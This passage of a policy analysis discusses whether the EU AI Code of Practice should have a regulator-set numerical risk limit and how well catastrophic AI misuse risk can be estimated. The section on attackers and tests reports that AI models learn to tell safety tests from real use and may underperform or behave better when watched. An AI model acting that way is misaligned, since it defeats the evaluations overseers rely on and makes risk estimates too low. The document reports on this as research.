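In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in August 2025, Campos (2025) went through the finished text commitment by commitment. He was most enthusiastic about the duty to estimate risk. His example was a company that estimates the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people, given the safeguards in place, at "somewhere between 1 and 10%". He called such ranges semi-quantitative and considered them useful despite being wide. He suspected that some companies already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. He thought that under the Code governments would see the estimates, but the public probably would not.

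He spent less time on limits. He said the Code makes it normal for companies to have risk thresholds and leaves room for quantitative ones. He wanted companies to commit in advance to a measurable stopping point, such as a score of 70% on a particular test. This is a capability threshold, so a company could meet his request without estimating how many people its model might harm. He also suggested that companies make testable predictions about their safeguards, for instance that fewer than one person a month will get around them.

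At the end of the talk, Campos said the Code lacked whistleblower protection, which had been in earlier drafts, and stricter requirements for public transparency. He did not list a common numerical limit, as he probably would have if SaferAI had fought hard for one and lost.

His colleague Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code during the drafting, did raise the subject. Two days after the Code was published, he reviewed it in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He noted that companies still decide for themselves what counts as acceptable risk. He thought thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but were hard to define for all risks while AI risk management was so immature. He argued that future regulation should work towards them.

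Papadatos's model was aviation, which has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He converted this into one catastrophe every 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. His essay contains no comparable figure for AI.

This statement comes closer than any other about the Code from these months to requesting a numerical limit set by a regulator, and it leaves that limit to a later law. AI Frontiers published it after the text was final, and Campos gave his account later still, so both are indirect evidence of what SaferAI told the drafters. People often adjust their demands to what they have just got, so SaferAI may have asked for more in the winter of 2024 than it regretted losing in the summer of 2025.

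Campos also co-wrote the Oxford memo *Risk Tiers*, which pointed out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. That is a reason to use at least a common scale, since nobody can add up risks that each company measures differently.

The drafters may not have needed SaferAI or anyone else to introduce them to numerical risk thresholds. Campos lists Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi among the nine experts who drafted the safety chapter. Anderljung had co-written *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and Ziosi later led the work on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Wherever the Code's text resembles what an advocacy group wanted, the drafters' own research explains the resemblance equally well.

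### Groups that wanted a stricter Code

Other organisations pressed for tougher rules without focusing on numerical thresholds. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, responded to the third draft in March 2025. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said the safeguards had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft, referring to the narrower range of risks and the weaker protection for whistleblowers. She welcomed a change that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment, and supported regular updates so that the Code could become stronger over time.

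Marcus also observed that the Code largely collected what companies were already doing or had promised to do. She thought this made it a useful tool for compliance, but that it would not raise safety standards by much. A limit set by a regulator would be one way to raise them, but she did not propose one.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) commented on all three drafts. On the first, it asked for an explicit mention of "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk and for risk assessments before the release of every general-purpose model. On the second, it counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm duties instead, along with public risk assessments and independent evaluation. By the third draft, CAIDP thought the text was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

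These requests are about how binding the rules are and who can check on providers. They would make a numerical limit more effective if there were one, because a limit has little effect when providers are only "encouraged" to respect it and no outsider can verify that they do. CAIDP sat in the working group on risk identification and assessment, where a proposal for numbers would most naturally have come up.

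It is unclear where two other think tanks active on the Act, Pour Demain and The Future Society, stood on numerical limits in the Code.

### Groups that had other priorities

Some organisations thought that the drafters were already paying too much attention to catastrophes. In its comments on the first draft in late 2024, CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the list of systemic risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was evidence. The list began with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and ended with discrimination.

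CDT Europe objected partly because it saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much risk of cyberattacks or weapons compared with existing technology. It also argued that providers who spent effort on those risks would have less left for well-documented ones, and that small companies and open-source projects had little to spare. The first argument is now weaker for cyberattacks, because by 2026 leading models could complete the simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time.

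CDT Europe asked for four changes to the list:

- The risk of "large-scale illegal discrimination" should cover discrimination in any highly consequential decision, whether or not it is large in scale or clearly illegal.
- The list should include the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of people without their consent.
- It should include invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.
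- It should run from the least to the most speculative risk, or state that the order means nothing.

CDT Europe called for "a more explicit, evidence-based weighing of risk probability and risk severity". It wanted the drafters to do this weighing and use the result to rank the risks. It did not ask for providers to quantify their risks, for any figure, or for a level above which a model must stay off the market.

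CDT Europe and SaferAI agreed that nobody knew how likely an AI-enabled catastrophe was. CDT Europe concluded that such risks should rank lower until there was better evidence, while SaferAI's Campos thought that companies should be made to produce estimates, however rough. Explicitly weighing the risks might not have helped CDT Europe's case, because a small chance of a million deaths can outweigh a near-certainty of many lesser harms. It would also require deciding how many rights violations are as bad as one death, which a digital-rights group would have good reason to resist.

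CDT Europe also worried that efforts to prevent systemic risks could suppress legitimate speech, because it is not always obvious whether a biological analysis will lead to a vaccine or a weapon. This concern applies to limits of any kind. A tighter limit on the risk from biological weapons would presumably push providers to block more borderline requests, including those from honest researchers.

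The third draft widened the split, with a list of selected risks that every provider must assess and an appendix of other risks that providers might consider. A week after it appeared, CDT complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks left out discrimination and harm to privacy, although the Act's recitals mention both.

A joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, followed in the spring. It appears in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) from 5Rights Foundation, which works for children's rights online, and a copy from CDT (2025) apparently has the same wording. The signatories protested that the draft had made it voluntary to address threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

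According to the letter, providers could argue that they did not have to inform firms building on their models about an optional risk the providers had not selected. The signatories also argued that the Code would be a poor template for later technical standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. They had reason to worry about what a harmonised standard would take from the Code, since the standard will carry more legal weight.

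WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, warned in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's third draft undermined fundamental rights and affected transparency, risk assessment and copyright. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2024) began its comments on the first draft with the Code's title and principles, particularly the idea of trustworthiness, which had appeared in the consultation's title.

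These groups were arguing about which risks a provider has to assess, not opposing numerical limits. That question comes first, because a rule on acceptable risk, numerical or not, applies only to those risks. If the third draft had capped the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, discrimination and child sexual abuse material would still have been in the optional appendix. A group with a few weeks to comment and one letter to send to the Commission had little reason to use them to ask for a cap.

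## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

A provider that sets its own limit and a regulator that sets one for everybody could both arrive at 1 in 10,000 per year. So the case for letting a regulator decide can't depend on the regulator picking a better number. It depends on four premises:

1. The people exposed to the risk did not choose it.
2. A provider gains from releasing a model but bears little of the harm.
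3. A provider can loosen its own limit once the limit gets in the way.
4. Nobody can compare or add up limits that each provider defines differently.

The conclusion is that a public body should set one limit for all providers. Koessler and colleagues largely agree. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", although they would rather companies set limits than have no limits.

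Safety researchers have already debated this question for oil platforms. Norway's petroleum rules require each operator to write its own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, much as the Code now does for AI providers. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, analyzed this arrangement using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. They concluded that if such criteria exist, the authorities should write them, because criteria written by industry would not generally serve society. A later report from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, describes four options for the rules, including improvements to the current system and additional requirements.

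### The people at risk did not choose it

An AI-assisted attack could kill people who have never used an AI model. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of those affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, but no provider could ask everyone a catastrophe might harm. The nearest substitute for their consent is a decision by a public body that answers to voters. It is imperfect because a model sold in the EU could harm people anywhere, and most of them can't vote there. However, they have no say in a company's decision either.

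The best objection is that the same people also benefit without having chosen to, for example from a medicine that researchers found with a model's help. A limit that ignored benefits could block a model that saves far more lives than it puts at risk. Koessler and colleagues agree that benefits should count, but they want regulators to weigh them when setting the limit, so that larger benefits can justify a looser limit.

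To decide how much risk was acceptable in shipping, maritime regulators worked out how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it causes, measured by airlines' revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. Somebody therefore has to judge the benefits, and a provider is hardly a neutral judge of its own product.

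A common limit still has the drawback of treating a model that speeds up medical research the same as one that writes advertisements. A strict limit may block the medical model even though its risk is worth taking. If the limit is loose enough to allow the medical model, it also lets the advertising model impose that much risk for very little benefit.

### Providers gain from release

Suppose a provider worth €100 billion can release a model now or spend three months on another safeguard. Releasing now earns the provider an extra €300 million and gives its customers €200 million in benefits, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs €1 trillion. The expected damage is €1 billion, twice the combined gain. But the provider can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most €100 million, a third of what it gains. It would therefore release the model even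 if its estimates were honest.

The internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, sees less of a conflict. Its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) argues that providers have the expertise to evaluate their own models and that minimising risk is in their own interest. The paper makes these points against compulsory testing by outsiders, but they also apply to setting risk limits.

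The provider has an interest in avoiding the risk, but that interest is too small. In the example, the provider would pay up to €100 million to avoid the risk, which is a tenth of the risk's total cost to everyone.

A better objection is that a regulator that knows little about models could set a limit that nobody can meet, or one that changes nothing. A provider's knowledge helps in estimating how large a risk is, but knowing that does not settle whether to accept it. According to a summary from the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, some members of an expert group that met in November 2024 regarded risk tolerance as a normative question and the level of risk as an empirical one.

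Even there, providers lack some of the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. The hypothetical cyberattack calculation needed both kinds of information.

### Limits that providers can rewrite

Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the estimate. Fixing a limit in advance makes this harder, even if the provider sets the limit itself. If the provider has also published the limit, critics will notice if the provider raises it.

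This helps, but a provider has the most reason to change its limit when the limit blocks a release, which is also when the restraint matters most. Some providers have since rewritten their limits. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that keeps to a strict limit on its own may lose customers to a rival with a lax one, leaving the public hardly any safer. A common limit would remove that disadvantage, at least within the EU market.

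Governments can also loosen limits, and one that wants a domestic AI industry may be tempted to. But unlike companies, governments usually have to follow a procedure in which others can object.

A more serious difficulty is that a provider that can't change a public limit can still change its own risk estimate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the provider estimates its model's risk at 1 in 8,000, a few slightly more optimistic assumptions will bring the estimate under the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn of this and suggest two remedies. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or they could require companies to ask separate assessors about each step towards the harm, so that no assessor can easily steer the total. A public limit therefore needs a regulator with enough staff and access to question the calculation.

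### Limits that nobody can add up

A common scale alone would not solve this problem, because somebody also has to act on the total risk. Suppose five providers set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and five others set 1 in 1,000. If their risks are independent, they jointly allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 180, nearly all of it from the five laxer providers. Everyone can see this total, but each provider is following its own rules and none is responsible for the total. Only a body with authority over all ten could reduce it, either by setting one limit for everyone or by dividing a total limit among them.

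Public authorities also differ from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from different industries and countries ranging from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, a factor of 100,000. Europe has no agreed approach even for industrial sites where major accidents can happen. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed practice in seven member states and found significant differences. Germany used a purely qualitative method that did not assess the frequency of accidents.

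An EU body that wanted to set a limit for AI would therefore have no established European figure to copy, and would have to choose and defend its own.

### A limit can become a licence

Under a plain limit, a provider whose model is just within it has no duty to reduce the risk further. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, the model's risk is 1 in 12,000, and a cheap filter would bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000. The provider may skip the filter and tell critics that the regulator considers its model safe enough.

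The usual remedy is to add a second, lower limit, as the UK nuclear industry does. When a risk falls between the two limits, a company may stop reducing it only when the cost of the next safeguard is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The provider in the example would then have to install the filter. This answers the objection, although Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called the approach vague and blamed it for excessive caution.

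Some researchers would do without fixed limits. Aven and Vinnem (2004), also writing about Norway's offshore industry, proposed managing risk by cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. This is compatible with Aven's later argument that the authorities should write the criteria, because that argument applies only if there are criteria. Even without a limit, someone has to decide how much a company should spend to prevent a death. A provider that made this decision itself would have the same conflict of interest.

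### Whether the Code could contain a public limit

Even if a public body should set the limit, the Code may not have been the right place for it. The AI Office had appointed the drafters for their expertise, and nobody had elected them to decide how much risk society should accept. In a discussion of thresholds at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, experts from AI companies, SaferAI, the AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgments. The OECD's account of the discussion adds that putting a threshold in numbers can hide those judgments.

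Eco stated the legal objection most clearly. It described the AI Act as a "democratically agreed balance" of interests and argued that the Code must not impose requirements beyond the Act's. On this view, any further requirements would have to go through the legislature.

"Beyond" is hard to interpret here because the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far. Article 56 also requires measures for managing these risks to be proportionate to them, and Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds could be one way to ensure this. They also cite Article 9, on high-risk AI systems, which requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment.

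The drafters had to fill this gap somehow, and leaving the decision to providers was also a choice. Setting a figure would have been a larger step, because the Act places the duty to mitigate on providers and gives no basis for preferring 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The Code is voluntary, but that only slightly weakens this objection to setting a figure, since providers that refuse to sign can expect closer scrutiny.

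The objection is strong against a figure chosen by the Code's drafters, but weak against a public limit in general, because Parliament and the member states could write a limit into law or let the Commission set one, and they did both with the compute threshold.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also complained about the drafters' mandate, but they thought the drafters were taking something away from the law rather than adding to it, as eco thought. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that they wrote to the Commission about the third draft. Like the civil society groups, they objected that addressing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

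### What the companies objected to

Google and Microsoft also argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. Google's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) said the second draft showed "scope creep" and contained measures without a legal basis. According to the companies' entries in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of lobbying, Google's German subsidiary sent the summary to the finance ministry in Berlin on 17 February 2025, and Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) went to the economics ministry on 8 April.

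Neither paper mentions a numerical limit on risk, nor does eco's. All three objected instead to compulsory assessment by outsiders. Microsoft and eco cited Recital 114 of the Act, which they read as allowing either internal or external testing. The companies may have opposed a common limit in workshops or meetings, but their papers don't show that they did. Given their objection to compulsory outside testing, they would presumably also have resisted letting outsiders decide how much risk their models may pose.

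Their other main complaint was about proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure should not be more burdensome than its purpose requires. Microsoft warned that some provisions would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit, and wanted companies to be able to concentrate on the most important risks. Google wanted every disclosure duty to be necessary and tied to an explicit objective of the Act. It also complained that the draft's performance indicators "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, complained of costly reporting and compliance duties.

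Google's remark about incentives would also apply to a numerical limit, which rewards low estimates. The complaint about wasted effort applies less, because a limit on risk doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard and a provider could choose the cheapest one that works. A provider whose model is clearly far below the limit might need to do little more than show that it is, though this could still be expensive if the risk is hard to estimate.

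The think tank Center for Data Innovation raised a different objection in its 2024 *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*. It asked the AI Office to separate actual from speculative risks and to base providers' duties mainly on risks already observed. A limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened would not be based on an observed risk. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so this is partly an objection to the Act itself. Waiting to observe the worst harms would also mean acting only after a catastrophe.

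Industry groups were happier with the final text. The BSA (2025), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed its flexibility and its closer fit with the Act. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) also found it closer to the Act, but criticised its testing duties as very broad and vaguely worded. A numerical limit would have made it clearer how much risk is too much, though Bitkom did not ask for one.

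### What experts said in the Oxford survey

Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts who should set thresholds, in a survey published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They ran it with the OECD from mid-September to mid-October 2024, just before the first draft of the Code. A separate public consultation, open from late July to 1 October, drew 45 participants.

They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, about 44% had taken part and 116 people had completed the survey. Academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the respondents. Nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

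Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 people answered the question of who should set thresholds. The paper discusses average scores, which also imply a minimum share of people who agreed or disagreed. An average of 1.08 means at least about 54% agreed, because nobody can score above 2 and anyone who does not agree scores 0 or less.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score | What the average implies |
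|---|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 | More than half agreed |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 | No clear majority either way |
| Governments alone | −0.42 | At least a fifth disagreed |
| Companies for now, governments later | −1.03 | More than half disagreed |
| Companies alone | −1.43 | At least 71% disagreed |

The respondents clearly rejected leaving the decision to companies. They also leaned against leaving it to governments alone, so the survey only partly supports the argument for a public limit. A regulator that consults everyone and then decides by itself falls between the options.

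Their views on what kind of thresholds to have were also mixed:

- They agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (+1.25), but disagreed with having only a single such threshold (−0.67). They wanted separate ones for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (+1.22).
- They supported capability thresholds (+1.13) about as much as risk thresholds (+1.07).
- They mildly agreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers (+0.62). Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement in the survey.
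- They wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (+1.46), but were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

These results describe the people who answered and can't show what experts in general think, let alone the European public. The researchers chose whom to invite, and more than half of the invitees did not take part. Some respondents had a stake in the outcome. Those who agreed to be named include staff of Microsoft and Google, Papadatos of SaferAI, and Anderljung, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter.

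Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have suggested to respondents that they are. Their question about who should decide also covered every kind of threshold, including those for computing power, so a respondent who wanted a panel to set the compute threshold may have had no view on who should set the limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

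## Whether the risk can be estimated well enough

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Aircraft fly enough hours for engineers to learn how often parts fail. No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far, so estimates of the yearly probability have to rely on reasoning about events that have not happened.

The estimate doesn't need to be exact. If a model's risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the threshold is below that range, the model fails despite the tenfold uncertainty. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the threshold falls within it, the result depends on which end of the range is compared with the threshold.

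Most published estimates from 2025 and 2026 have ranges about as wide as that second one. They help in comparing safeguards and can show that some hypothetical models would be far over a strict limit, but they can rarely show that a model is safely under the limit, which is what a provider would need.

### How researchers build an estimate

The most developed method comes from SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets it out in six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks:

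1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that breaks into small companies and holds their data to ransom.
2. Split each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that say something about each factor.
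5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that reached a given score on the test.
6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty, into a range for the total.

In the cyberattack models, the second step gives four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues further split the chance of success into the steps of the attack, which they took from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success given that the attacker has completed the previous one. Murray and colleagues then multiply these chances, as in the invented cyberattack example.

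Benchmark scores don't measure these chances directly, so experts have to guess how the two are related. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot of the approach, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses structured expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

For the last step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the product is, and it depends heavily on whether the errors in the factors are related. If each of the four factors could be three times higher or lower than the best guess, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 in each direction when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and by a factor of 81 when they all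 go the same way.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that most current risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

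The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

The baselines come from security companies, government agencies, police, the trade press and case studies. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. For the tests, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has AI models find, exploit or repair real software flaws.

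Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

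For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts, giving it five different professional personas. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also much narrower than the baseline ranges. This excluded the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average, so some of the fall was unrelated to AI. Under a numerical limit, an error like this could let a dangerous model pass.

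Only one scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities for the attack steps differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

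The human estimates were also very lopsided. Their average was above the middle half of the results, so at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were better than the average. With the same data, a provider might meet a limit if it used the median but exceed it if it used the average.

Two further features make the results hard to compare with a limit on catastrophes. The risk models estimate average yearly damage in dollars, and Murray and colleagues say they would need to model rare extreme cases separately. The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, because attackers can still get around most safeguards. A provider with strong safeguards would have to add a factor for the chance that an attacker defeats them.

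Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider comparisons more reliable, for example when deciding which step of an attack defenders should make harder first.

### Worms and epidemics

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, has focused on rarer and larger harms. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. The two recent precedents are the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Two such attacks since 2009 suggest a probability of about 13% per year.

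They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events, what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare kind of attack code that such worms need. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and had 17 to 21 respondents per round. The figures are medians:

| Question about 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
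| Chance of a worm that costs $10 billion or more, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI gave hackers this ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from the first major worm, without further AI progress (90% range) | $2.4 billion ($0.47–12 billion) | $1 billion ($0.11–7.8 billion) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
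| The same, if AI gave hackers this ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Experts and superforecasters broadly agree that the ability would make a very costly worm about three times as likely. They agree much less on the absolute risk, and the 90% ranges span a factor of 25 for experts and about 70 for superforecasters.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Experts' estimates of the chance of one huge worm imply expected damage of $2.4 billion, but their figure was $15 billion when Halstead and Righetti asked about all worms together. Smaller worms can't easily explain the difference, since the largest attacks should cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible and put more weight on their other methods. That is reasonable, but a provider near a risk limit would also have a strong incentive to discount the higher figures.

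For biological weapons, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on what AI can do.

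Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems.

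These figures are uncertain but high enough to matter for a limit. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 120 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk. If the experts overestimated the rise tenfold, it would still be 12 times the limit. But the estimate is for a hypothetical set of abilities, and someone would still have to establish that a particular model has those abilities and that its safeguards don't stop attackers from using them.

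### How such forecasts have fared

Researchers can check forecasts about the steps towards a catastrophe, even though they can't check a forecast of the catastrophe itself before it happens. The best test so far comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks that are important for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

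Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI models gave no measurable help in the trial, although most forecasters had expected a large effect. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other.

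Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about what AI models can do. Most of the biology experts thought AI would reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 already matched top virologists on the written test. Respondents in the worm survey expected AI to enable hackers to write the necessary attack code around 2030. A few months after the survey, Anthropic's Mythos produced 181 working attacks on flaws in Firefox, while an earlier model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative, though they do not think any publicly available model has met their definition.

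Experts expected AI to pass tests later than it did and to help real people more than it did. A regulator can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin, because the errors go in different directions at different steps. Better measurements of each step would help more. After forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together, although the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

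### The lack of a track record

Insurers can check a flood-risk model against records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledges that no comparable records exist for catastrophic AI risk. Waiting for disasters to provide them would defeat the purpose of modeling the risk.

SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant developed from such faults the same year. The commission later set a benchmark that each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance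 of core damage a year.

This is good evidence that a flawed estimate can be useful, but weaker evidence that anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to enforce a limit. A reactor has a known set of parts, and engineers can list most of the ways it can fail. But an AI model can do many different things, and its developer doesn't know the people using it.

The lack of data is worst for the largest harms, even in cybersecurity. Ordinary ransomware attacks are common, and there are two recent precedents for a major worm. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the US grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week to cost $100 billion. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Advocates of a numerical limit mostly care about harms of this size.

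Even common attacks provide only a limited check on risk estimates. SaferAI has not yet compared its risk models with real incidents. Records of attacks rarely show whether the attacker used AI, and according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, estimates of AI's share of the damage will probably stay uncertain even after the attacks have happened.

### Attackers who adapt, and models that notice tests

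SaferAI's models hold defences constant, but companies that lose money to attacks improve their security, and attackers switch to whatever pays best. A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that these reactions could change the total damage far more than any error in the estimated probability of a single step. He would rather ask experts to estimate the total directly, so that they can take everything into account.

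SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It conceded that the models' biggest drawback is probably their assumption that defences stay fixed, and said it would like to use both narrow and broad questions. The worm survey used both and got conflicting answers, which shows that asking for the total doesn't remove the problem.

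Estimates also go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt. Halstead and Righetti think AI that is better at hacking would raise the risk from worms for up to about three months, while users are still installing security updates. They think the longer-term effect is unclear because software makers can use the same AI to find flaws before release. A yearly limit would average over both periods. A provider would probably have to recalculate the risk whenever it released a new model or attackers or defenders changed their methods.

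Test scores can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the expert report of that name, finds that AI models learn to tell safety tests from real use. If a model performs worse or behaves better in a test than in real use, the risk estimate will be too low, however carefully the experts do the rest. A provider can treat the test result as a minimum and add a safety margin, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. The problem is most serious for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions.

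Describing the risk in words instead of numbers would solve neither problem, because an assessor who calls a risk "low" relies on the same tests and has to guess at the same reactions.

### False precision

A figure such as 0.6% looks like a measurement even when it comes from a handful of guesses. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that complex models were justified with so little data, because each additional step needs another guess and the result looks more accurate than it is.

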